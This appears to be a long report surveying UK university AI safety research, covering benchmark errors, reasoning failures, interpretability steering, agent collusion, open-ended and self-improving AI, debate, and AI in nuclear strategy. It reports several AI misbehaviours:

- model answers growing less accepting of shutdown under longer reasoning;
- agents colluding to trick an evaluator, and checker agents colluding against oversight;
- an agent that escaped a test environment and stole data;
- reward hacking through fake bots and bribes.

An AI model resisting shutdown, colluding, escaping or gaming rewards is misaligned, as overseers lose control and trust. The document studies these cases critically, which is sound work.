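A simple calculation shows why small harms might matter so much. Suppose three safeguards can each stop a cyber attack from causing a national collapse: backup power, a working government and a public that believes official advice. If each fails one time in 100, independently of the others, all three fail together one time in a million. If years of neglect and disinformation raise each failure rate to one in ten, all three fail together one time in 1,000. The risk is then a thousand times higher, although no single change looks like a catastrophe. It is higher still if the failures also make one another more likely, as Kasirzadeh expects.

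Her own illustration is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have destroyed trust, mass surveillance has silenced critics, and automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. AI-driven cyber attacks then black out parts of three continents, markets crash, and riots follow. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

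She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, citing Covid-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. But the world recovered from the pandemic, partly because the same connections let scientists share data and countries trade vaccines. Her scenario also depends on an enormous cyber attack to set off the collapse, and preventing such attacks is as much a technical problem as a social one.

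Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh says the complexity is an advantage because it gives regulators a reason to watch for warning signs. That would help if they knew which signs to look for, but she leaves the critical thresholds to later research. Until somebody finds them, nobody can say whether a given AI ethics project reduces the risk of catastrophe, or by how much.

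Kasirzadeh's argument shows that a sharp line between social and existential harms is hard to defend. She limits it to social harms that are "critically significant", so it gives more support to research on disinformation, finance or policing than to a study of museum robots, which needs some other justification. She also wants strict central control of the most advanced AI, to deal with the decisive route. For the accumulative route, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find. A public register of police AI could be a small part of that network, if someone compared it with what the regulators of banks and power grids were seeing.

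## Testing and understanding language models: Edinburgh's School of Informatics and work on groups of agents

Researchers at Edinburgh's School of Informatics study how often language models are wrong, which is harder to find out than it sounds. A regulator watching for warning signs in these models would need to know this first. The researchers argue that hospitals, police forces and companies already use the models, so safety depends on measuring and explaining their mistakes. Some of them also study what happens when many models interact.

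### Mistakes in the answer key

For several years, developers commonly announced new language models with their scores on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from law to virology. Students had helped its creators collect the questions from free online sources. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) investigated how many of the questions and official answers were sound. Fourteen experts rechecked 100 questions in each subject, 5,700 in all.

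The experts first checked whether the question and its options were clear. They then looked for a single correct option and compared it with the answer key. The researchers estimated from the results that 6.49% of the whole test is faulty. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, and one presented sending the American army to West Africa as a way to prevent Ebola outbreaks. An econometrics question referred to "equation 16" without including the equation.

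Ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on virology, and between 86% and 93% on the sound questions alone. The largest Llama 3.1 model rose from 16th place to joint first, but the models' scores were too close for either ranking to mean much. Only 43 sound virology questions remained, and one question separated joint first place from fifth.

The results in law and formal logic are more worrying, because models did about as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, or better. A model that knew the subject should often disagree with a wrong answer key. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the test during training. If so, a high score is poor evidence that a model can answer a new legal question.

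### When longer reasoning gives worse answers

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and more reasoning usually improves the result. Aryo Gema, who led the MMLU study, then worked with Edinburgh colleagues and researchers at Anthropic to look for cases where more reasoning makes the result worse. They tested nine models from several developers in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025).

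In one of their tasks, the researchers tell the model that it has, say, an apple and an orange, include as many as five irrelevant pieces of mathematics, and ask how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. They wrote 2,500 such questions and varied the length of the model's reasoning, either by asking for more or less of it or by having the model answer each question five times and comparing its shorter attempts with its longer ones.

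Claude Opus 4 got nearly everything right with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% when it reasoned at length. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1 got about 70% right in its shortest attempts and 30% in its longest. Comparing short and long attempts gives weaker evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, because a model may reason for longer when it has already gone wrong. But Claude also got worse when the researchers asked for more reasoning, which is harder to explain in this way.

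The models' written reasoning suggests that they try to use everything in the question, relevant or not. Something similar happened when the researchers asked models to predict 500 students' grades from their habits. Hours of study predicted grades best, but as Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress. Showing it a few other students' habits and real grades largely corrected this.

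The researchers also asked models how they felt about being switched off and replaced by a better assistant. With longer reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted this fell from 60% to 47%, while the share for OpenAI's o3 rose from 72% to 76%. These were multiple-choice answers, so they don't show that Claude would resist being switched off, and Claude often wrote that it was unsure whether its preference was real. Still, a developer who tested Claude only with short reasoning would have missed the change.

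Longer reasoning had little effect on most of the other safety questions and did no harm on standard arithmetic tests. The researchers designed their main tasks to find failures, so a hospital can't use the percentages to estimate how often a model will fail on ordinary work.

### Changing the numbers inside a model

A model's written reasoning does not always show how it reached its answer. Freedman and Toni found this at Imperial when they compared models' stated reasons with their choices. Interpretability researchers therefore study the numbers inside the network.

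A language model can give a wrong answer even when the correct information is in its prompt. For example, a hospital might include its new guideline in the prompt, and the model might still answer from an older one it learned in training. In 2024, Yu Zhao, Pasquale Minervini and colleagues at Edinburgh studied such conflicts between prompts and training in fairly small models whose weights anyone can download.

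The researchers start with many questions, each with an attached document that contradicts what the model has learned. They run the model on each question and copy the list of several thousand numbers that one of its middle layers produces. They then sort the lists into two groups, according to whether the model answered from the document or from memory.

The raw lists are hard to interpret, so the researchers pass them through a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, which its developers have trained to rewrite each list as a sum of a few patterns, or features, chosen from many thousands. For example, with lists of only three numbers, it might produce

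(2, 5, 1) = 2 × (1, 2, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 1).

In this example, the first feature has strength 2 and the second has strength 1. The researchers compare the two groups and might find that the first feature is usually strong when the model relies on memory, and the second is usually strong when it follows the document.

That is only a correlation, so they test it by changing the strengths. Setting the first to 0 and the second to 3 gives (0, 3, 3). They put this new list back into the model and let it finish its answer. If the answer now follows the document, the features probably help to control the choice.

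The real method changes many features at once. Zhao and colleagues used it to make models rely more on either the document or their memory, and it worked about 10% better than earlier ways of editing a model's internal numbers. Shay Cohen's group at Edinburgh has used a related kind of editing to make models more truthful and less biased.

The method requires researchers to first sort the examples correctly, which is easy when they know what the document says and what the model would have answered without it. To find features for deception, they would need examples in which they knew the model was deceiving someone, and they might mislabel its most successful lies as honest answers.

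### How agents learn to keep prices high

*Position* (2025), a paper on systems of language model agents, describes how an agent can accept another's false statement, which can then gain credibility as agents pass it on. The Cooperative AI Foundation says in *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* that making only individual models safe is "insufficient".

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has funded university work on groups of agents through its systemic safety grants. Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, Vaishak Belle and Cohen lead a project at Edinburgh on agents in competitive and cooperative games. It aims to understand how competition or collusion might emerge "without designer intent", according to AISI's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*. Yali Du leads a project on cooperation at King's, and Syed Zaidi and colleagues lead one on telecoms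 at Leeds.

Suppose two shops each let an agent set their prices every morning. The table gives each day's profits, with shop A's first.

| | B sets a high price | B sets a low price |
|---|---|---|
| **A sets a high price** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A sets a low price** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

On any single day, A earns more by charging a low price whatever B does. A earns 5 rather than 3 if B's price is high, and 1 rather than 0 if B's price is low. The same is true for B, so both charge low prices and earn 1 each, and their customers benefit.

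The shops compete every day, though. Suppose B's agent starts with a high price and then copies whatever A did the day before. If A undercuts B for one day and then goes back to a high price, it earns 5 and then 0, less than the 6 it would have earned by keeping its price high. If A charges a low price every day, it earns 14 over ten days instead of 30. An agent that tries out different prices to raise its profit can therefore learn to keep them high. If both agents do this, customers pay more, even though nobody told the agents to collude and they never exchanged a message.

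Language models may not need to learn this by trial and error, because their training data includes a lot of game theory. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard game of this type, with the same payoffs. The strategies then played each other for 1,000 rounds at a time. The neutral strategies usually began by cooperating and then copied the other player. When two of GPT-4o's neutral strategies played each other, they cooperated 99% of the time.

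The King's researchers treat this as good behaviour. It would be good between neighbours who share a water supply, but between the two shops it would amount to price-fixing. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) lists the "boundary problem" of distinguishing cooperation from collusion as one of the obstacles to adapting human remedies, such as audits and rewards for whistleblowers, to AI agents. A developer can't solve this problem just by training agents to be more cooperative or less cooperative.

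Agents that can talk may collude more directly. A forum post, *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, describes simulated auctions with three buyers and three sellers. The agents received instructions on how to send messages and permission to stay silent, but they still formed cartels.

For AI safety, the most serious case is collusion between agents that are supposed to check each other's work. Some plans for controlling advanced AI depend on one model reporting another's misbehaviour, or on two models arguing against each other. If each agent has an incentive to report, but both do better when neither does, then staying silent corresponds to the high price in the table.

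Agents can collude in this way even if they meet only once, provided they can recognise each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. With the payoffs above, two copies earn 3 each, and a player who switches to any other program earns at most 1. In the paper's experiments with such programs, cooperation increased as the programs learned more about one another. A developer might therefore try to stop a checking agent from finding out which model it is checking, though this would be hard if the models have recognisable styles.

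Something similar may already have happened outside the laboratory. Duclaux and colleagues cite 2026 reports of incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents worked together to trick an evaluator and some ended their own runs to get information for others.

### Four agents or sixty-four

Du's group has since moved from studying pairs of agents to studying large groups. One of the games in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, by Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), works as if each agent had £1 to keep or put into a shared pot. The game doubles the pot and divides it equally among all the agents. If everyone contributes, everyone ends up with £2. But an agent gets back only 50p from the pound it contributes in a group of four, and about 3p in a group of 64.

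In another game, everyone loses a reward in a disaster unless at least half the group contributes. In the third, agents share a stock, such as a fishery, that they can exhaust by taking too much.

The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for users who wanted either collective or selfish behaviour. They then simulated 2,000 generations of users copying the model and instructions of more successful users. The table shows how many users ended up asking for collective behaviour and how well the groups did, where 100% is the best possible result.

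| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Result, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Result, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pot | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Avoiding a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared stock | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In small groups, a few users who all want collective behaviour sometimes end up together by chance. They can do so well that others copy them. This almost never happens in a group of 64.

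The agents in these games had only two choices each round and couldn't talk, build a reputation or change their strategies partway through. People use contracts and reputations to deal with this kind of problem, and the researchers conclude that large groups of agents will need something similar. The figures are a reason to build such arrangements, but they are a poor forecast of how agents would behave under them.

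Researchers at City St George's, University of London, and two universities abroad reported in August 2026 that groups of identical agents doing the same task could reach opposite outcomes merely because one group was larger.

The Leeds project looks at agents that share a goal but fail to coordinate. In *Safety and Risk Pathways in Cooperative Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Nezami, Bano and colleagues (2025) built a team of five agents to manage a mobile phone network. For example, one allocated radio capacity, another turned its plan into code, and a third checked the code. The researchers gave the agents 32 combinations of personas.

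Coders with a "minimalist" persona followed the plan more predictably than those with the default persona. But by the fifth run, the teams whose code scored worst tended to have a minimalist coder and a strict checker. Their code may have followed the plan and still been poor, or the strict checker may have marked it more harshly. The checker's scores alone don't show which explanation is right, so an independent marker would have made the experiment more informative.

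### Results about models that companies have replaced

The Leeds team used GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old when the study was published in November 2025. None of the models in these studies is now among the most capable. A university project can easily take a year or more to fund, run and publish, while companies replace their models every few months. A critic could fairly ask why anyone should act on results from older models.

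Some of the results date quickly, including some from King's. In the February 2026 version of the study of large groups, Claude did worst at sharing the pot when every user wanted exploitative behaviour. The team later changed the wording of the instructions and replaced the Gemini and GPT models with newer ones. GPT then did worst in mostly selfish groups, and Gemini did best. The earlier GPT model had also done badly at avoiding the disaster in groups of 16 or more, partly because it invented rotas that the other agents had not been told about. Its successor did much better.

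However, larger groups generally did worse in both versions, largely because a contributor to the pot gets back less of its own money in a larger group. A new model could contribute more, but the rules would still give it the same incentive to keep its money.

Flaws in a test also persist as new models replace old ones. An error in MMLU's answer key affects how every model is scored, and researchers can use the same checks on later tests.

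The findings on reasoning fall somewhere in between. The problem affected models from several companies, and *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports it in models that work with sound, where training with a different reward removed it. Developers may have fixed it in current language models too, but someone would have to test them to find out. The change in answers about being switched off has less support. Only Claude Sonnet 4 showed it consistently, so for now it is best to treat it as a fact about that model.

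Researchers can reuse interpretability methods on a new model, but not the features they found in an earlier one, so they have to train a new autoencoder for each model. This requires the model's weights, which the leading companies keep secret. University researchers can test their methods on open models, but only the companies can readily apply them to the models most people use.

*Why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful* criticises the work on agents for a different reason, arguing that simple games are too unlike the settings in which people use agents. It proposes separately measuring the abilities and tendencies behind cooperation, such as whether an agent considers what would happen if everyone acted as it does. Researchers could repeat these measurements on each new model, but would still have to show that the results predict what agents do in a real market.

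## Open-ended learning at UCL: capability research and its claim to safety

Tests of language models go out of date partly because people write them by hand and the models soon become too capable for them. An open-ended program could keep inventing new tests, and researchers at UCL say this makes their work useful for safety as well as for building more capable AI. Their leader, Tim Rocktäschel, has now co-founded a company that aims to build AI that improves itself, so it matters a good deal whether they are right about safety.

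### The DARK Lab

Rocktäschel's group is the Deciding, Acting, and Reasoning with Knowledge (DARK) Lab, part of UCL's Centre for Artificial Intelligence. It specialises in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The lab says it works on environments that provide "a constant stream of novel observations without reliable reward functions". A robot exploring an unfamiliar building, for example, has no measure of success comparable to winning a chess game, so it has to work out for itself what to learn and in what order.

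The lab has close ties to companies. Rocktäschel managed a reinforcement learning team at Meta and then led the open-endedness team at Google DeepMind while he was a professor at UCL. Of the five former doctoral students on the lab's list, two went to Google DeepMind, one went to Anthropic, one went to AISI, and one co-founded the company Weco AI. Pasquale Minervini, who now studies language models at Edinburgh, was a research fellow at the lab.

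### A definition that needs an observer

People had used "open-ended" loosely for decades, mostly about evolution and simulations of it. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) tried to define open-endedness so that researchers could measure it. All eight, including Rocktäschel, worked at Google DeepMind.

Their definition involves an observer who studies a system's outputs and tries to predict later ones. The outputs might be aircraft designs, scientific papers or successive versions of a program that plays a game. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's average error in predicting output number T after studying the first t outputs. The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is an output T′ further on with

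ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).

An observer who stops studying will therefore always meet something harder to predict than what came before. The system is learnable if

ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T,

so that studying more outputs always makes the later ones easier to predict. A system that is both novel and learnable is open-ended for that observer.

As a made-up example, suppose the error is the number of outputs between the last one the observer studied and the one they are trying to predict.

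| Outputs studied | Error on output 30 | Error on output 40 |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 20 | 30 |
| First 20 | 10 | 20 |

The error grows from left to right, which is novelty, and shrinks from top to bottom, which is learnability.

A television showing random noise fails the test of novelty. The observer soon learns how often each shade of grey appears, and after that no picture is harder to predict than any other. If someone keeps switching the television to new and unrelated kinds of noise, each change brings a surprise, but studying the earlier kinds doesn't help the observer predict the next, so the system isn't learnable.

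Whether a system counts as open-ended can depend on the observer. A machine that keeps designing new aircraft may be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse could learn nothing from the designs, and an alien that already knew everything about flight would find nothing new in them.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is one of the paper's main examples. It trained by playing against itself, and the outputs are the successive versions of the program. Its moves surprised professional players, who studied them and improved, but later versions could still beat them. An average player would eventually be unable to learn from it. AlphaGo is also limited to Go, so it can't combine ideas from different fields as a scientist might.

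Other systems eventually run out of novelty. AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated world, has 25 billion tasks to practise on, yet the novelty starts to level off after about a month of training. POET evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them, and sometimes moves an agent to another course. Skills learned on one course can help an agent cross another that it could not have mastered by training there directly. Even so, POET will stop producing anything new once its agents can handle every kind of terrain it can generate. Hughes and colleagues account for this by calling a system open-ended up to a time limit, which for AdA is about a month.

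The researchers concluded in 2024 that language models were not open-ended, because a model learns from a fixed collection of text and an observer with enough time and memory could learn the same patterns. People may find the model endlessly surprising only because they forget so much. The researchers said that retraining a model on new data, or giving it an outside check on its ideas, might change this. Developers now do much more of both.

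### Does superhuman AI have to be open-ended?

Hughes and colleagues argue that any AI system that beats people at a wide range of tasks will have to be open-ended, because it would need to discover things that nobody knows. A model can learn existing knowledge from human writing, but people rarely write down how they made a discovery, including the failed experiments and abandoned ideas. So it would be very hard to collect texts that teach a model how to discover things. The system would have to form hypotheses, test them and build on the ones that survive, as scientists do.

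Earlier open-ended programs struggled to produce things that were both new and interesting to people. Language models have a part in this plan because they learned a good deal about human interests in training, so they can suggest variations on an idea and pick out the promising ones.

This is a good argument that superhuman AI will learn from its own experiments, but it doesn't quite show that the AI must be open-ended in the paper's sense. A system that outdid every human scientist could then stop improving, and it would no longer be novel. It could also make discoveries that nobody can understand, and then it wouldn't be learnable for people.

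The need for people to keep learning is also the paper's best link between open-endedness and safety. If people can't understand what a system produces, they can't oversee it properly, and by definition it is no longer open-ended for them. Researchers who want an open-ended system therefore have a reason besides safety to keep it understandable, perhaps by designing it to teach its users.

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge other problems. An open-ended system might discover things that help attackers, or pursue the wrong goal once it acts outside a simulation. It would be hard to steer, because it often has no stated objective to adjust and is unpredictable by design. Society might not adapt quickly enough to its inventions. The researchers call solving these problems a minimum requirement for any open-ended system worth building, but mostly suggest research directions.

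Learnability alone is a weak safeguard, because people can understand an invention and still be harmed by it. A new poison could be surprising and instructive to a chemist. An observer's predictions could also improve on average while missing the one output that does serious damage.

### Two models argue before a judge

A person who can't check an expert's answer may still be able to judge an argument about it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at OpenAI proposed having two AI systems argue against each other, hoping the truth would be easier to defend than a lie. Early experiments were discouraging. Two studies in 2022 found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text, and researchers who tried language models as debaters in 2023 found no benefit.

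Akbir Khan, then an EPSRC-funded doctoral student at the DARK Lab, and colleagues from UCL, Anthropic and elsewhere got a much better result in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024). Each question was about a science-fiction story and had one right and one wrong answer. Two copies of a language model read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge had not read the story and saw at most 900 words of argument. A tool marked which of the debaters' quotations came from the story.

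For comparison, some judges saw only the question. Others heard from a single adviser, a model that argued for one answer and answered their questions. Half the time, the researchers assigned the adviser the wrong answer. The table shows how often the judges chose correctly.

| What the judge had | Language model as judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
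| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | 89% |

The last human figure comes from an earlier study and is probably too low for these questions, which Khan and colleagues chose because they had clear answers. The human judges were 21 people, chosen from 30 for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. They could also tell fairly well when they might be wrong. In debates where they couldn't ask questions, they were at least 75% sure of their verdicts on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

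The researchers also made the models more persuasive by having a model write up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. In debates, this helped the side with the right answer more than its opponent, so the judges became more accurate, but they became less accurate when they heard from a single adviser. The single-adviser result is a useful warning because developers often train models on people's ratings, and people can rate a convincing answer highly whether or not it is true.

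The adviser is a fairly weak baseline, however, because it defends a wrong answer half the time, which an ordinary chatbot doesn't set out to do. The comparison may therefore overstate debate's advantage over normal use. The judges also lacked only the story, whereas a superhuman system might reason in ways that no judge could follow. Without the quotation tool, a dishonest debater could have made up a different plot. Both debaters were copies of one model, which would make it easier for them to collude if they ever had a reason to.

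A larger study later in 2024, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, supported part of the result. Debate again did better than a single adviser who had to defend an assigned answer. It also did better than the judge alone when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see. Results were mixed on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate therefore looks promising when the judge lacks documents, but less so when the judge can't follow the reasoning, which is the harder problem with superhuman AI.

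In the abstract of a 2025 ICLR lecture, *Open-Endedness, World Models, and the Automation of Innovation*, Rocktäschel presents debate as a practical result of combining open-endedness with language models. That seems generous, since three rounds of argument about a fixed question don't produce endless novelty. Rainbow Teaming, which Khan's fellow student Mikayel Samvelyan helped develop, fits that description better because it automatically searches for many different ways a language model can fail so that developers can correct them.

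### When a system sets its own goals

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, accept the 2024 definition but draw a gloomier conclusion from it. A novel system will produce some later output that is harder to foresee, however much an observer knows today. Someone who uses such a system for biology research can't predict what it will discover in the next year, and one discovery might be a dangerous virus.

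In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward gives people some idea of what the system will learn to do. An open-ended system may have no stated objective, only a process that favours variety. Its designers can try to build their values into that process, but the system may learn different ones. Sheth and colleagues compare this with evolution, which favoured people who had many descendants but produced people who like sugar and use contraception.

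The system's goals can also change while it runs, so a safety test from January may be out of date by June. If something goes wrong, the cause will be difficult to find, because a small change early on can lead to very different results later. Systems that are each safe on their own might still cause one another to do harm.

Sheth and colleagues think developers can't have safety, speed and novelty all at once. In drug discovery, for example, people need time to check each new result. They suggest limiting how far an output may depart from earlier ones, and using monitors that use little compute to pass suspicious cases to more careful ones. They also propose a separate open-ended system to look for dangers before the main one reaches them.

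The mathematical part of their argument proves less than it seems to. Professional players can't predict AlphaGo's next move, but they know it will be legal. People can be sure that a system will stay within certain limits without knowing what it will do inside them, and Lomuscio's proofs at Imperial give this kind of assurance. The contrast with ordinary reinforcement learning is also too sharp. OpenAI's researchers knew exactly what reward they had given their boat-racing program, and its behaviour still surprised them.

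The argument is much stronger for systems that act in the world. A program that writes and runs its own code has no rulebook like Go's, and someone has to decide what it may do before knowing what it will try. Working slowly would give people more time to decide, but competing companies have good reason to hurry.

### Recursive Superintelligence

Rocktäschel left Google DeepMind and co-founded Recursive Superintelligence with Richard Socher, a former chief scientist at Salesforce. In April 2026, when the company was four months old and had about 20 staff, *Four-month-old Recursive Superintelligence raises $500m* (Pratty, 2026) described it as London-based. According to The Decoder, its first funding round eventually reached $650 million and valued the company at $4.65 billion. The round was several times the £60 million that the two new public AI laboratories led by UCL and Oxford will share.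 *Recursive Superintelligence*, a page from the lead investor, GV, names eight founders, including Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia, a pioneer of open-ended algorithms.

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system builds a better version of itself, which builds a better one still. Recursive calls this the "fastest path to superintelligence" and wants to automate AI research first and other sciences later. Rocktäschel draws on the science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem, who imagined knowledge growing too fast for people to absorb. Rocktäschel wants machines to get past that barrier. But he and his co-authors wrote in their 2024 paper that people must be able to learn from an open-ended system to oversee it. Machines that produced knowledge faster would make this harder, unless they were also very good at explaining it.

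Schlak (2026) reported in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* that, as of July 2026, no AI system could produce a complete and improved copy of itself, though some could improve small parts of their own software. Clune put the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. Zitong Yang, who had just finished a doctorate on the subject at Stanford, was more doubtful. He pointed out that people still chose which code the AI should improve, and that AI was not good enough at judging its own results. A system that can't tell whether a change has helped may get stuck after one attempt.

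In October, Recursive released Flint, a free coding model that its own AI had largely built, according to *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI* (Constantin, 2026). Flint has 40 billion parameters and can run on a laptop.

Rocktäschel is still principal investigator of the DARK Lab, according to London Tech Week's *Tim Rocktaschel*, a biography in use in June 2026 that lists Google DeepMind among his past employers. He is also one of five leaders of BOLD, the new public laboratory across Oxford, UCL and Imperial, according to ELLIS's *BOLD Fellow in London / Oxford* (2026). He combined UCL with a job in industry before, but a founder usually has more to gain from a company's success than an employee does. The students and public funders who rely on his advice about open-ended AI have reason to keep that in mind.

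### The case for building it anyway

Clune says he has lost sleep over the dangers, and he co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* calling for more attention to AI safety. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he nevertheless gives three reasons for going ahead: the benefits will probably outweigh the harm, somebody will build self-improving AI anyway, and open-ended methods can make AI safer.

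The benefits Clune hopes for include cures for all diseases, and enough food, clean water and education for everyone without further damage to the planet. If superintelligence could provide these, a delay would lead to many preventable deaths. But Clune doesn't estimate the chance of a catastrophe, so readers can't tell how he weighed it against the benefits. Most of these benefits would still be available after a delay, whereas extinction would rule them out permanently. His argument supports building superintelligence at some point, but he would need a further argument for building it as fast as possible.

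There is decent evidence that others would continue if Recursive stopped. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, has set up its own laboratory for recursive self-improvement, and two former Anthropic researchers have raised $200 million for a company with a similar aim (Dina, 2026, *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*). But each of these companies can use the others to argue that its own restraint would be useless. Even if somebody is bound to build self-improving AI eventually, Recursive's money and talent may bring it sooner, leaving less time to make it safe.

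Socher also argues against a general pause, which he thinks would only help whichever company is ahead. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Richard Socher's startup is teaching AI to build itself*, reports Socher's view that other countries wouldn't slow down until they were in the lead. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants an agreement, but it doesn't make Recursive's own work safer.

Clune's claim that open-ended methods help with safety has the most research behind it. He and others at Recursive have built programs that automatically look for surprising abilities and faults in language models. But developers can use such tools without building an AI that improves itself, so the tools are a better reason to fund open-ended testing than to found Recursive. The search can also miss simple faults. Even amateurs can learn the strategies researchers have found for beating rebuilt versions of AlphaZero,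 AlphaGo's successor. Hughes and colleagues conclude that novelty and learnability "give no guarantee of coverage".

Socher is confident that people will stay in control because Recursive chooses the rewards and environments its AI uses to improve. One of his stories suggests that this may not be enough. An AI told to raise a company's customer satisfaction score could do so fastest by creating a million bots to ring the hotline and give top marks. When told to use real customers, it offered them $1,000 gift certificates for a perfect rating. And the DARK Lab specialises in settings where reliable rewards don't exist.

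He also expects the market to help, since a company that had spent billions on a misaligned AI would turn it off. Lichtenberg notes that this assumes the AI can be turned off. The company would also have to notice the problem first. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped from a test environment, broken into another AI company's system and stolen data. Schlak reports that several days passed before anyone discovered it.

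Clune promises that Recursive will put safety first and do more as its AI becomes more powerful. He doesn't say what test result would make the company slow down or stop, or whether anyone outside it would see that result.

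## AI in war and national security: King's College London and the intelligence agencies' partners

Competition pushes governments, as well as companies, to adopt AI quickly, and a government's haste could lead to war. Strategy scholars at King's College London study how states use AI and how their rivals react. They think some of the gravest harm could come from AI systems that work exactly as intended.

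Suppose a country keeps 100 nuclear missiles on lorries and moves them around to hide them. If an enemy can find and destroy half of them, the country can still hit back with the other 50, so the enemy has little to gain by attacking and is deterred. If better AI lets the enemy find 98 of the lorries in satellite images, the country has a strong reason to fire first in a crisis, before it loses nearly everything. This danger arises even though the software has no fault, and proving that the image classifier was robust would give the country more reason to fear an attack.

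States may also have a reason to take people out of the decision. An enemy may doubt that a leader would order a nuclear strike, but has less reason to doubt that an automated system would retaliate. Survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in 2025 suggest that automated nuclear threats may be more credible for this reason, so a government could make its threats more convincing by making its weapons harder to stop.

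Two departments at King's, War Studies and Defence Studies, do most of this work. The historian Michael Howard built up War Studies in the 1960s, and Lawrence Freedman, an emeritus professor there, wrote a standard history of nuclear strategy. Defence Studies has long taught British officers at the Defence Academy in Shrivenham. King's also has a Wargaming Network, which studies how to design war games and what people can learn from them. Kenneth Payne, professor of strategy in Defence Studies, has written about AI and war for years. He takes his questions from history and political science, asking when a threat works and how leaders misread each other, while King's computer scientists study cooperation between agents.

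### Approving a strike and judging it

Most military AI doesn't fire anything. Decision support software sorts intelligence, suggests targets or predicts what an enemy will do, and a person then decides. Language models are already part of this. US forces reportedly used Claude, through software from the company Palantir, in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, according to press reports collected by skyresearch in *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*

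Governments often promise that a human will approve any strike, but people can approve a strike without assessing it themselves. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down an RAF Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had misclassified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and its operators had about a minute to decide. British investigators found that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system.

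In September 1983, a warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles at the Soviet Union. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged the warning for himself and reported a false alarm. His reason for doubt was independent of the system, since he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles.

The speed of decision support can by itself make such judgement harder. If a system suggests 120 targets in a ten-hour shift, an officer has five minutes for each. That may be enough to confirm that a building matches its description, but not to find out who else lives there or to consider how the enemy will respond. Intelligence analysts have a similar problem with AI-produced assessments. The Turing's security centre examined this problem in *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues).

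### Language models in 21 nuclear crises

If officials are going to take advice from language models, it would help to know what the models tend to recommend. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had better technology and more nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

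On every turn, each model assessed the situation, its opponent and its own abilities, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions presented to them as descriptions without numbers.

| Kind of action | Options | Example |
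|---|---|---|
| Giving ground | 8 | Withdraw 50 km behind the border |
| Returning to the starting positions | 1 | All forces go back to where they were before the crisis |
| Diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure | 11 | Limited sanctions, or a full-scale assault |
| Nuclear warnings and first limited use | 5 | A tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| Wider nuclear attacks and threats against cities | 4 | Target major cities and demand surrender |
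| All-out nuclear war | 1 | Attack the capital and population centres |

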